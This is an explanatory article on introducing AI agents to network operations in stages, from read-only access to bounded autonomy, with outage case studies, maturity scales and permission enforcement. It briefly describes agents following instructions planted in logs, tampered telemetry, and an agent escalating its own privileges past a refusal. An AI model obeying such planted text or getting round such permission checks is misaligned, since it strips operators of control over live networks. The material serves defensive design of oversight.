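# Staged adoption of AI in network operations, from read-only access to supervised write access

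## What network operations involve, and why AI is allowed to read before it writes

Network operations means keeping a computer network running by monitoring it, diagnosing its faults and changing its configuration. Carriers, cloud providers and ordinary companies employ engineers, called operators, to do this, and some now give part of the work to AI agents. An agent here is a language-model system that calls tools over several steps to diagnose or change a network.

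The common advice is to introduce an AI agent in stages. In the read-only stage, it may query the network and report, but can change nothing. In the propose stage, it may also draft changes, which people review and apply. In the approved-write stage, it applies a change itself once a person has approved it. In the final, bounded-autonomy stage, it makes listed kinds of change without prior approval, within set limits. TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, grades the autonomy of networks on a separate scale, from L0 to L5. ONUG's *Afraid of AI in Networking?*, written for network teams by a marketing executive at the vendor Aviz Networks, gives a typical short version of the staged approach, in which AI first reads and explains, then runs low-risk workflows with approvals, then acts under tight restrictions such as one device or one site at a time.

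### The network and the work

A switch connects the machines in a rack or on the floor of a building. A router passes traffic between networks and selects its path. Larger networks also have controllers, which are programs that work out settings for many devices at once. Engineers divide the work of this equipment into planes. The data plane forwards the traffic. The control plane determines where traffic should go, which is called routing. To do this, routers exchange information about which destinations they can reach, using protocols such as the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The management plane consists of the interfaces and paths that people and their tools use to monitor and configure the devices.

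Network operators work in a cycle: they collect telemetry (the counters, logs and alarms that devices emit), use it to diagnose problems, change a setting, and check that the change did what they wanted. Most of the uses that engineers propose for AI fall in the first half of this cycle. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Network Operations*, an Internet-Draft by Rokui, Li and colleagues (2026) that is a work in progress and not a standard, covers troubleshooting, root-cause analysis, and detecting anomalies and misconfigurations, along with some automatic optimisation. Changes to networks are also routine. Each of Google's data-centre networks undergoes a hardware repair every 35 minutes on average and a controller software upgrade every two weeks, according to *CAPA* by Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024).

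The example throughout is an invented company with 2,000 switches that tries an agent on 100 of them. The agent proposes 20 changes a week. Most re-enable a port that shut itself down after a run of errors, but occasionally one edits a routing policy.

### A wrong diagnosis and a wrong change

If the agent blames a cable for an outage caused by a bad route, an engineer might spend half an hour on the cable. The network would be unchanged, and the engineer could look again.

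In July 2022, staff at Rogers Communications, a Canadian carrier, were tidying up configuration files when they deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core of the network. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, reports that routing information then flooded the core routers, which had no overload limit and crashed within minutes. Mobile service, home internet, business lines and emergency calls all depended on the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service, and full restoration took 26 hours. The management network also depended on the core, so engineers could not reach the routers remotely, and Rogers sent people to the sites. For about 14 hours, engineers could not pinpoint the cause because they had no error logs from the failed routers. Staff had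 also made several changes that night, and the engineers did not know which one to reverse.

Facebook's outage of October 2021 went much the same way. Facebook (2021) reports that during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity on the company's backbone instead took down every connection between its data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numeric addresses, then lost contact with the data centres and withdrew their own BGP routes, as designed, so the rest of the internet could no longer find the company. The normal access path and the separate emergency path both failed, so engineers had to travel to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them further. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours.

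Neither account involves an AI agent, but they show how far the effects of one bad write can spread. It can affect the routing system, services unrelated to the original task, and the path that engineers need for the repair. The Facebook case is also relevant to planning a read-only stage, because a command intended as a query changed the network. An agent's queries are harmless only if its permissions make changes impossible.

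Read-only access can also do harm. A wrong diagnosis does damage if somebody acts on it, and an early misdiagnosis at Rogers prolonged the outage. Network data can also leak, a concern that ONUG's article puts first, ahead of outages. But these harms mostly develop slowly or depend on the actions of a person, who has a chance to notice the problem.

### Google's failure records

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed all 103 post-mortem reports that Google had written on large network failures over two years. In nearly 70 of them, a management operation such as a software upgrade, configuration change or component replacement was in progress on the part of the network that failed.

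That is about two thirds, but the operation did not always cause the failure. Where engineers are always working on something, some failures will happen during an operation by coincidence. The figure also does not show how likely an operation is to go wrong. Google scheduled 58 operations in a typical week, but Govindan and colleagues warn against calculating a failure rate because the reports cover only new kinds of failure and some automated operations left no record for review.

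About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, against a target of a few minutes of downtime a month for the most important traffic. More than 30 left traffic with nowhere to go, often for a whole cluster of machines at once. In one case, an engineer meant to drain two devices (move traffic off them before work began), but a misconfigured wildcard drained hundreds. For operations of that scope, Google now requires two lists from separate sources, one of devices to drain and one of devices to leave alone, and the software rejects the change if the lists conflict.

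In a later Google study, Liu and colleagues attribute at least 58% of the outages in the company's data-centre networks since 2018 to management operations. They also describe a split between read and write access that did not arise because of AI. Monitoring tools may send read-only calls into a data-centre network from outside, but calls that modify anything must go through a small set of proxy services, which check permissions, limit the rate of change and monitor the network's health.

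### The argument for staging

Writes deserve more caution than reads, but justifying a particular order of adoption requires further premises, some stronger than others.

One reason to let AI read before it writes is that nobody knows beforehand how often an agent will be wrong on a particular network. A vendor's results come from other networks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, found comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis and much less complete evidence for configuration change. Networks also run on local rules that aren't in any manual. At Google, few people knew that routes to certain shared internal services had to have a path length of exactly three. One service broke this rule, drew all the company's internal DNS queries to a single cluster, and caused an outage. An agent new to that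 network would have had no way to know the rule either.

The next premise is that the company can measure the agent's error rate during read-only access, when each mistake takes up only some minutes of an engineer's time. It can let the agent diagnose faults on its 100 switches and compare the answers with what engineers eventually find. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an agent may name the right fault and still write the wrong fix. A good record in diagnosis therefore supports a move to the propose stage, but the company has to judge the agent's proposals before letting it write. At 20 proposals a week, it would have 200 after ten weeks. Four bad ones would suggest an error rate of about 2%, with a wide margin of error because the count is so small.

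The argument also assumes that a company can hand out authority in pieces and take it back. Bilal and colleagues write each rung of autonomy, numbered k, as a triple:

A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k)

The first two terms are the read and write tools that the agent may use on that rung, and G_k is the set of checks it cannot bypass. The company can add a single tool that re-enables ports and withhold the one that edits routing policy. Each tool then covers one action class, a group of changes with similar risk. Removing a tool prevents the agent from making further errors with it but does not fix errors already made.

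The Rogers outage shows the risk of treating success at one class of action as evidence about another. The change that caused the outage came in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high risk, but after the earlier phases went well, its risk algorithm downgraded the sixth to low. Staff then no longer needed extra scrutiny, senior approval or a laboratory test. The change deleted a routing filter, which was a different kind of action from the work that had earned the low rating. Likewise, an agent that has re-enabled 500 ports without a mistake has provided very little evidence that it can handle routing policy.

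If these premises hold, it makes sense to start with tasks where mistakes do little harm, count the mistakes, and grant write access for one type of action at a time. The premises do not establish whether the last stage is ever worth reaching, which depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much time and effort human approval takes.

### When the agent may act alone

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and q the chance that a gate stops a wrong one. A gate is a check outside the model that a change must pass before it takes effect. H is the harm if nothing stops the wrong action, and S the saving from not waiting for a person. An agent that acts alone saves S each time it is right, which is worth (1 − p)S on average. It causes H each time it is wrong and the gates miss the error, for an average loss of p(1 − q)H. The company should grant unsupervised write access when

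p(1 − q)H < (1 − p)S

Take illustrative values of p = 0.02, q = 0.9 and S = $200.

| Action class | Harm H | Expected loss p(1 − q)H | Expected saving (1 − p)S | Act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-enable a port | $2,000 | $4 | $196 | Yes |
| Edit a routing policy | $500,000 | $1,000 | $196 | No |

With these values, the answer changes when the harm reaches $98,000. To qualify to edit routing, the agent would need an error rate below about 0.4%, or gates that stop more than 98% of its errors.

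The calculation also shows why the company should not judge the agent by an average across all its changes. Suppose that 19 of the 20 weekly proposals are port fixes and one is a routing edit. The average harm is $26,900 and the expected loss per change is $54, so the agent easily passes the test. But the company gains $2,844 a week if it grants write access for all 20 changes, and $3,648 if it grants access only for the port fixes.

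The rule assumes that a human reviewer would catch every wrong change. Real reviewers miss some, which makes their approval less useful and strengthens the case for autonomy.

The other simplification works in the opposite direction. H is an average, and Liu and colleagues report strong evidence that the severity of outages has a long tail, so rare disasters can dominate the average. Phillips (2026), in *From automated response to reasoning*, cites an average downtime cost of $15,000 a minute from research by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software. At that price, an outage as long as the one at Rogers costs about $23 million. If one bad port fix in 200 set off such an outage, the average harm of a bad port fix would be about $119,000 and the expected loss $238, and port fixes would fail the test as well. The company can deal with this by narrowing the action class to exclude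 ports that link two switches, which could perhaps do that kind of damage, while keeping ports that serve a single desk, which could not.

### The cost of delay

Waiting for a person can cause an outage or lengthen one. Liu and colleagues allow each zone, a group of one or more neighbouring data-centre clusters, about four minutes of downtime a month. (They tie this to a target of 99.9% availability, but that would allow 43 minutes; four minutes fits 99.99%.) They write that any failure that needs human intervention will almost certainly break the target. There may also be fewer engineers available to respond. Nick Edwards, a Cisco vice president, told R&D World that the generation of engineers who built these networks is retiring, while an agent can monitor them without fatigue. Cisco sells such agents, but Edwards still wants a person to give the final go-ahead for now.

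This objection is a serious one under the decision rule, because the saving S grows during an outage. At $15,000 a minute, ten minutes of waiting cost $150,000. With that figure, the routing example has an expected saving of $147,000 and an expected loss of $1,000, so the agent should act.

Whether the agent should act depends on how much harm a wrong edit could do at that moment. If the harm stays at $500,000, the agent could be wrong in up to three cases out of four and the rule would still favour action. If a wrong edit could turn a local fault into an outage as large as the one at Rogers, an error rate of about 6% is enough for the rule to oppose action. An error rate measured in quiet weeks is also a poor guide to a crisis, when the agent would work from the same partial evidence as human operators. In one of the failures that Govindan and colleagues describe, the monitoring collectors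 were inside the cluster that had failed, so operators lost much of their view of it. In others, operators investigated the wrong anomaly before they found the right one.

Routing protocols already do much of the fastest repair by steering traffic around broken links without an agent or a person. Google considered slowing these automatic route updates for safety but decided against it because responding quickly to link and switch failures matters too much. An agent's speed therefore helps only with the remaining faults. For some of those, an operator can approve a narrow emergency action in advance. Google's engineers often drain a failed cluster before looking for the cause. A drain is easier to reverse than a routing edit, but some drains have caused overloads.

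Speed can also cause harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that IT teams are rushing to fix security flaws that AI uncovers, and that some of the patches cause system failures.

The objection does succeed against long trials of low-risk actions. If the company's 2,000 switches generated proposals at the same rate as its 100, there would be 400 a week. If those were all port fixes, each week without autonomy would cost $76,800 on the figures above, and ten weeks would cost more than one bad routing change. That is a good reason to grant autonomy for port fixes early and for routing edits later.

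### Scripts that already write

Another objection is that networks have accepted changes from software for years without this staged process. Phillips notes that many teams already automate tasks such as backing up devices and updating their software. Why should an agent have to start with read-only access when a script does not?

Careful operators test new software before deploying it widely. When Google changes the software on the switches at the top of its server racks, it may begin with laboratory tests, then update 0.1% of those switches in one small cluster. It watches them for a few days or a week, then moves on to larger groups.

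Google has reasons for this caution. One of its upgrade scripts brought links in and out of service in a fixed order. After engineers introduced a new way of bundling links that needed a slightly different order, the script cut a whole cluster off from both of the company's wide-area networks. In another incident, a bug altered the model of how every data-centre network should look, and automation that treated the model as correct began a huge number of simultaneous changes to match it. Limits on the rate of change held most of them back. Other companies face the same hazard. Microsoft traced a worldwide outage in November 2026 to a software defect that had gone unnoticed in its gateway servers since July, and said that AI agents were not involved, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). A routine traffic shift helped expose the defect,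 and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers stopped responding.

A script takes the same steps whenever it meets the same conditions, and an engineer can read those steps before it runs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a test it has passed covers less of what it may do later. A team can therefore test a script once per version but has to keep measuring an agent. An agent also takes in text from logs and tickets, and Bilal and colleagues list instructions planted in such text, along with tampered telemetry, among the threats to these systems.

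A company that checks its agent's changes should also check the changes its old scripts make. At Google, the proxies handle management changes from every workflow. The rate of incidents from such changes, adjusted for the size of the network, fell by 73% between 2018 and 2022, and their total duration fell by 82%. Liu and colleagues could not run a controlled experiment and do not claim to have proved that the proxies caused the decline, but this system was their main investment in reliability over those years. The company with 2,000 switches could start by checking changes from the scripts it already runs, before the agent makes its first change.

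## How maturity levels divide the work between people and machines

TM Forum's scale covers everything that people and software do to run a network, so a company's existing scripts count towards its network's grade. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) splits this work into five activities. Intent means setting a goal without specifying how to reach it. Awareness means collecting and filtering data about the network, and analysis means locating a fault and working out what it affects. Decision means choosing a remedy, and execution means applying it.

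| Activity | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | People | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Both | Both | System | System |
| Decision | People | People | People | Both | System | System |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Both | System |

At L0, software helps people monitor the network, and they do the rest by hand. At L1, it carries out specific, repetitive tasks that people have configured in advance. At L2, it runs closed loops for particular equipment under fixed rules. The table still assigns decisions to people at L2, presumably because they decided what should happen when they wrote the rules. An L3 system responds to changes in real time, within certain parts of the network and under policies that people can reprogram. An L4 system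 works across several parts of the network and acts on predictions. L1 to L4 apply only to selected kinds of work, while L5 applies to all kinds of work.

### From L3 to L4

Responsibility for three of the five activities shifts between L3 and L4. The system takes over analysis and decision-making completely, and people begin to share goal-setting with it. TM Forum describes systems as assisting humans up to L3, and humans as assisting machines from L4.

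At L3, the company with 2,000 switches might write a policy that re-enables a desk's port five minutes after the errors stop. At L4, the company would state that no desk should be offline for more than ten minutes, and the system would work out the rule.

People still share responsibility for intent at L4 because goals can conflict. A closed loop that switches off equipment to save power may work against another that keeps spare capacity for customers. TM Forum acknowledges that an L4 system may not be able to resolve such conflicts, and leaves choices between customer experience and carbon footprint to people until L5. It also expects some operators will never adopt L5 because they may not want to exclude people completely.

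3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards, has its own version of the levels, which the website iTecSpec reproduces in *Generic classification of autonomous network level*. In this version, people may also specify in advance how an L4 system translates a goal into action and how it evaluates the result.

The table also makes L4 look more automatic than TM Forum intends. Under the blueprint's L4 target for fault management, the system handles at least 90% of fault types automatically, but people still review high-risk commands and certain repairs, and technicians still visit sites to work on hardware. A network could therefore meet this target while still requiring an engineer to approve its riskiest changes.

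TM Forum proposes that operators reach L4 in two phases. From 2025 to 2027, they would concentrate on 20 kinds of work, with agents running closed loops inside a single part of the network. From 2028 to 2030, several agents would work together across the whole network.

### How a network gets its score

An assessment covers one scenario at a time. A scenario combines a type of work, such as fault management, with a part of the network, such as the radio equipment that connects phones. TM Forum lists 11 types of work, including network planning, network change and energy saving. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) allows either a network or part of one to be graded.

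The Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET) turns the level definitions into questionnaires. TM Forum's *GB1059 Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET) v1.0.0* (2024) reports that only a few leading operators had developed their own mature tools. Each question has a weight and several possible answers. One sample question on radio network faults, worth 5%, covers how irrelevant alarms are filtered out. The answer is A if the system filters them automatically, B if the system follows rules that people have defined, C if people use the system to filter them, and D if people filter them themselves. Option A always represents the most automation, according to TM Forum's *GB1059L RAN Network Optimization Questionnaire v1.0.0*, and a scoring page calculates the total.

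Two dozen operators tried the tool in 2024. The first questionnaires did not give comparable scores, so TM Forum revised them and most of the operators repeated the exercise. In the core network, the average score was 2.5 for fault management but 3.5 for stability. The same equipment can therefore have different levels for different tasks.

Later results vary even more. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* summarises self-assessments by 45 operators from 2024 to 2026. The mean score was 3.9 for energy efficiency, 2.7 for fault management and only 1.9 for network change, which includes changes to equipment and configuration. Network change is the work for which an agent would need write access. Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum on the tool, attributes the low score to complex older systems and the difficulty of combining data from different parts of an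 organisation. The averages are only roughly comparable because each operator chose which scenarios to assess, so they come from different groups of operators.

Levels can also differ within one scenario. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports an L4 validation covering three of the five categories of radio fault. Even so, some operators combine their levels into one figure. Telefónica, for example, uses a weighted average across parts of the network and types of work, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026).

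An average does not show how work is divided between people and machines. If the five activities in the table had equal weight, a network rated 3 for every activity would average 3. So would a network rated 4 for execution, awareness and analysis, 2 for decision and 1 for intent, although its engineers would still make most of the choices.

### Four functions that designers can automate separately

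An influential early model by Sheridan and Verplank placed all automation on a single ten-level scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

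TM Forum's rows for awareness, analysis, decision and execution correspond closely to these functions, and its scale adds intent. But the 2000 model was a method for choosing how much to automate. Designers were supposed to consider first how automation would affect the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people doing the work, and then how reliable the automation was and what harm a wrong decision or action could do.

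Under that method, the company could fully automate the reading of port counters and permanently leave routing decisions to engineers, without the manual part being a sign of immaturity. On a maturity scale, however, higher levels look like progress, and more than 60 companies have signed TM Forum's pledge to work towards L4. Some people inside the programme share the older concern. In TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, asks what the point of L4 or L5 is if nobody wants to use the capability or it costs too much.

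The evidence behind models of this kind is disputed. Replying to comments by the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that the gap between the models' predictions and real life is frustrating. The four functions are still useful for recording who does what, but they are a weaker guide to how well engineers will perform once their work has changed.

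### Four rungs for language-model agents

TM Forum's levels describe a whole operation, while Bilal and colleagues classify individual agents by what they are allowed to do. On the lowest of their four rungs, a read-only copilot searches and summarises records and suggests queries. An analyst agent runs the queries itself, uses diagnostic tools, compares several hypotheses and reports a probable cause with its evidence. The main danger with an analyst agent is that its explanation may be coherent but have little connection to the actual fault.

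A write-limited planner-executor drafts changes and may apply some of them through a small set of approved tools. A closed-loop controller monitors the network continuously and acts within narrow limits, with automatic rollback (a return to the earlier state) if something goes wrong.

Bilal and colleagues placed 13 evaluated systems on these maturity levels. They counted one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors, but found no system that had demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Four of the five planner-executors had carried out changes, mostly in controlled settings such as testbeds. None of the evaluations covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, applying it and undoing it. The counts depend partly on judgement, because no second person classified the systems independently.

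### One port fault at each stage

Suppose a port that serves one desk in the example company shuts itself down after repeated errors. In the read-only stage, the agent reads the port's error counters and the switch's log, and reports that a damaged cable probably caused the errors. An engineer replaces the cable, decides to re-enable the port and enters the command.

In the propose stage, the agent also drafts the command and the check that should follow it. The engineer reviews the draft and applies it. In the approved-write stage, the engineer only approves the draft. The agent then applies the command and checks whether the errors return.

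In the bounded-autonomy stage, the agent re-enables the port without asking, because the company has listed this kind of change as allowed and the port serves a single desk. The company might limit the agent to one attempt a day. If the errors return, or if the port links two switches, the agent has to refer the fault to an engineer.

| Stage | Functions in the 2000 model that the agent performs | Rung in Bilal and colleagues | Nearest TM Forum level |
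|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Acquires and analyses information | Copilot or analyst | No good match |
| Propose | Also helps select the decision | Planner-executor that cannot execute | No good match |
| Approved-write | Also carries out the action after approval | Planner-executor | About L3 |
| Bounded-autonomy | Performs all four for listed changes | Closed-loop controller | Between L3 and L4 |

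The first two stages have no good match on TM Forum's scale because activities are automated in a different order there. At L2, the system already executes everything while people make the decisions. In the staged approach, an agent takes on awareness and analysis first and execution later. TM Forum's order suits scripts better than agents because an engineer can read a script's steps before it runs.

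The company could therefore have an L2 script that re-enables ports and a new agent that can only read. The agent might raise the network's score for analysis without write access, or it might not affect the score. Under the 3GPP definitions, which iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces, a task still counts as human if a person does it with tools, which could include an engineer consulting a copilot.

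TM Forum's levels also do not show whether a person has to approve a change. When a task is marked "Both", it could mean that the agent proposes a change and an engineer approves it, or that each handles different faults. The 3GPP text explicitly leaves the form of collaboration open. An L2 script that re-enables every port after five minutes needs no approval, while some commands at L4 still need review. 3GPP's own level 3 is similarly broad for port faults. The system finds root causes under instructions people have specified, and for certain faults it also determines the repair, according to iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level*.

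Bounded autonomy falls between L3 and L4 because the agent makes the decision, as in L4, but only people set the goals and limits, as in L3. If the agent also helped turn general goals into new rules, it would be closer to L4.

The rungs in Bilal and colleagues fit the stages better, but the planner-executor covers both the propose and approved-write stages. The researchers do distinguish the two in their notation, which divides an agent's tools on rung k into three sets:

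T_k = T_k^read ∪ T_k^propose ∪ T_k^execute

The company's agent enters the approved-write stage when the last set is no longer empty. For the port fault, that happens when the company adds the tool that sends the command to the switch. The copilot and the analyst do different amounts of work with their access, but both belong to the read-only stage because neither can change the network.

### Whether a level is evidence for moving up

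The main criticism of maturity levels is that they describe what a system can do but not what evidence would justify giving it more authority. This is largely true of the ANLET questionnaire. On the sample question, a system that filters alarms automatically earns the top answer, however often it discards real ones. A network could score higher because its software does more of the work, even if it does that work badly.

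TM Forum's wider method does include measures of results. Operators are supposed to record a starting level and performance figures, analyse the gaps, test a solution in a pilot, and introduce it in one operating company before the others. The figures include repair times and the proportion of major changes that succeed at the first attempt. If that proportion is s and the operator makes N major changes, TM Forum estimates the resulting major faults as

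(1 − s) × N

If the example company makes one routing edit a week and 98% succeed, the formula gives about one major fault a year. That assumes every failed edit causes a major fault, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, a success rate for changes is much closer to what the company needs to know before it grants write access. But TM Forum measures performance separately from the maturity level. Its 90% target for L4 fault management measures the share of fault types the system handles, and the blueprint leaves the target repair time blank for each operator to set.

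Operators that assess themselves can also exaggerate their maturity. Qian Bing predicted that without external review, every operator would reach L4 by 2025. TM Forum has since introduced a validation service in which certified evaluators submit assessments for independent audit (*DTW Ignite*, 2025). According to Bain, 13 operators had published about 40 validated assessments. Audits make exaggeration harder, but even a truthful answer about whether a person or a machine filters alarms doesn't show how often the filtering is wrong.

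Tests on live networks come closer to meeting the criticism. TM Forum (2026) announced in March that it would work with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think-tank, to test operators' networks in China. PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026), a promotional release from November, reports the first such assessment of a core network. Using a month of production data, assessors found that 98.3% of diagnoses were successful, and the network scored 3.8.

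In the release's results, about one diagnosis in 59 failed, but the release does not give the number of diagnoses or explain how the assessors defined success. It also gives no success rate for repairs, so it offers little support for letting the system make changes.

Bilal and colleagues address the criticism more directly by attaching obligations to each rung. They write these as a contract:

C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

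T_k and G_k are the tools and gates, as before. R_k is the evidence the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts. U_k covers how to introduce, undo and record changes, and B_k limits costs, delay and risk. For the port fault, R_k might include the error counters, the log entry and proof that the port serves only one desk.

That evidence could justify re-enabling one port but would not show that the agent is ready for the next level. The contract includes success criteria for advancing, such as quick rollback when a change makes things worse, but no numerical thresholds. Bilal and colleagues present the contract as a template that users have to fill in and calibrate.

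No single threshold would suit every change at the same level. With the harms, savings and gates assumed earlier for the example company, unsupervised port fixes are worthwhile at error rates below 50%, but routing edits only below about 0.4%. Both are network changes, so the company could not use an ANLET score for network change to judge whether its agent was ready to make either of them unsupervised.

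## How read, propose and write permissions are enforced

An agent's permissions only limit it if software outside the model enforces them. The contract that Bilal and colleagues attach to each rung lists the agent's read, propose and execute tools, along with its required evidence, gates, rollout duties and budgets. An auditor can check whether an agent kept to the contract by examining E, the record of every tool call and its output. The conditions include:

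- evidence(E) ⊇ R_k
- cost(E) ≤ B_k
- g_k(a, E, Π, I) = 1 for every executed change a

The record must contain all the required evidence and stay within budget. The function g_k equals 1 when the company's policy Π permits the change, the evidence supports it, the change passes the gates, and it preserves the invariants I. Invariants are properties that must always hold, such as every switch staying reachable for repairs. An agent that changes nothing automatically preserves the invariants, so this condition does not protect against harm caused by reading.

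An audit finds a breach only after it has happened. To prevent breaches, Bilal and colleagues propose putting checks in the program that runs the model. Before each tool call, the program confirms that the tool is in the agent's permitted set and that the budget has not run out. If the tool can write, the program also runs the gates. When a check fails, the program stops and refers the matter to a person. None of the studies in their survey evaluated an implementation of this design.

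The design depends on classifying tools correctly, because the gates run only for write tools. Facebook engineers intended the command behind the 2021 outage to check capacity, so they might well have classified it as a read tool, in which case it would have skipped the gates.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

Telling the agent in its prompt not to change anything makes changes less likely, but the model might misread the instruction or follow conflicting text in a log. If the agent has a tool and a password that allow changes, a switch will accept a change from it regardless of the prompt.

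*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the networking company Arrcus, recommends telling the model what its limits are. The model then makes fewer proposals that the software has to reject, and it can explain why it is referring a problem to a person. The draft still requires the software to check every proposal against the rules.

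### Following one request to the switch

Suppose the company's agent is in the read-only stage. It finds a port that shut itself down and tries to turn it back on.

The request starts at the agent's tool list. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers a list of tools for the model to choose from. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Extensions for Network Equipment Management* (Zeng, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a draft from Huawei, proposes separate tools for reading data, editing a draft configuration and committing it (making it live). The company can offer the agent only the reading tools. If the agent asks for any other tool, the program that runs the agent rejects the call.

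But a tool's name does not guarantee what it does. In the same draft, one tool's description limits it to commands that show information, but an example uses it to send a ping, which puts traffic on the network. If the tool passes on any text it receives, it could also pass on a command that changes something.

If somebody lists a write tool by mistake, the MCP server should refuse calls to it. The server may run on the switch, on a controller, or on a separate machine that runs the company's existing scripts. *Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Huawei and several European companies, suggests labelling each tool with its type of operation, its risk and whether it needs approval. The agent can use these labels to plan, but a separate enforcement point has to apply the policy before the tool runs.

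The design by Zeng and colleagues returns a refusal as an error, and they suggest the remedy "Escalate role or use lower-privilege account". An engineer can decide whether a higher role is appropriate. If an agent could make that decision itself, a refusal would only delay it briefly, so the company should not give it a second account.

The credential matters most if the earlier checks fail, because the switch accepts or rejects a request based on the account that sends it. In sample code from Yang and colleagues, one tool accepts any list of devices and any sequence of commands, then logs in to each device with a stored administrator account. The tool has an input for choosing a credential, but the code never uses that input. The sample is only an illustration, but a company that copied it would give every caller administrator rights.

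*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026), another draft, instead proposes registering each agent as a separate user with its own permissions. The company could create a read-only account for its agent only on the 100 trial switches, so the other 1,900 would reject the agent's login. This protection disappears if the agent passes its request to a management system that logs in with its own, more powerful account.

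### The check on the switch

The switch can check the request using the Network Configuration Access Control Model (NACM) (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018). Unlike the drafts, NACM is an approved internet standard. It covers NETCONF, a protocol for reading and editing device configurations, and RESTCONF, a similar protocol that works over the web. If the agent can also log in through the command line, the company needs to restrict that route separately.

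The switch takes the username from the secure connection, finds the user's groups and checks the request against an ordered list of rules. The first matching rule permits or denies the request. If none matches, the defaults permit reading and executing operations but deny writing. The agent's attempt to turn on the port therefore fails with an "access-denied" error.

The switch also counts the writes it denies. If the agent is supposed to have no write tools, a denied write from its account means that an earlier layer failed to block it. The counter combines denials for all users since the last restart, so engineers would need the logs to identify the source. The company can test the whole arrangement by sending a harmless write from the agent's account to a laboratory switch and confirming that it fails.

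By default, an account that cannot edit the configuration can still execute operations, some of which could interrupt traffic. Bierman and Bjorklund give the example of an operation that resets an interface. A user needs permission to read the interface and to execute the reset, and the defaults grant both unless the device's data model marks the operation as restricted. The company should permit its agent to execute the specific operations that read data and deny all others.

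NACM also does not cleanly separate proposals from changes. Some devices keep a candidate configuration, a draft that takes effect only when committed, and an agent could put its proposals there. But NACM applies the same rules to the candidate as to the running configuration, so an agent allowed to edit a setting in the draft is also allowed to edit it on the live switch, if the switch accepts direct edits. Denying the agent the commit operation would not prevent those direct edits.

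In the propose stage, it is simpler to keep the agent's account read-only and have the agent put its draft change in a ticket. An engineer can then apply the change from an account with write access. In the approved-write stage, a separate program could hold the write credential and use it only after a person approves the change.

### Smith and Pai's rules for acting alone

The draft by Smith and Pai covers only agents in the bounded-autonomy stage, and the March 2026 version has expired. Smith and Pai say the draft's rules draw on experience with such systems, but they report no trial or incident data on how well the rules work.

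Developers first write an action registry, a fixed catalogue of everything the software can do. Each entry gives the action's inputs, its risk and whether it is reversible. The operator chooses from the registry to make an allow list, and can also write a block list, which takes precedence. The agent may therefore use only the actions in

(registry ∩ allow list) − block list

If the model suggests an action outside the registry, the software discards it, however persuasive the model's explanation. The agent may not edit its own lists. Leaving an action off the allow list already excludes it, but the block list also protects against somebody adding a forbidden action later by mistake.

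Other rules limit each action to a single target, such as one port or one routing peer, so they would reject a wildcard like the one that drained hundreds of devices at Google. They also bar the agent from acting on management interfaces or loopback interfaces, which often give the device a stable address. The software recognises these interfaces partly by name. Operators can add others, and would need to wherever management traffic shares ordinary links. At Rogers, the management network depended on the core network, and a search for interfaces with "mgmt" in their names would not have revealed that.

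The operator also sets a risk ceiling. Clearing a counter is low risk, turning an interface on or off is medium, and changing a routing metric is high. The default ceiling is medium. For anything above the ceiling, the agent opens a ticket and waits for approval.

Some actions remain forbidden even if an operator wants to allow them. They include editing routing policies or route filters, changing management access, and running arbitrary commands. These rules would have forbidden the deletion that brought down Rogers' network.

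When a check cannot run, the software should block the action. For example, if it cannot consult the registry, it treats the action as unregistered. The agent starts with remediation off and dry run on, and an operator has to switch both settings before the agent can apply changes. This makes it harder to enable autonomy by accident. The draft also includes rate limits, rollback rules, and controls for stopping or pausing the agent.

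These rules favour inaction. Smith and Pai argue that leaving a fault for a person generally does less harm than making a wrong change. That is reasonable for most of the example company's routing edits, but less so during an outage. Under the default ceiling, an agent would need approval before it could change a failing link's routing metric to move traffic elsewhere. The company could raise the ceiling for that one action in advance, provided it kept other high-risk actions off the allow list.

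### Opening one action class

Suppose the company has tested its agent and wants to let it re-enable ports that serve a single desk. It could use these settings:

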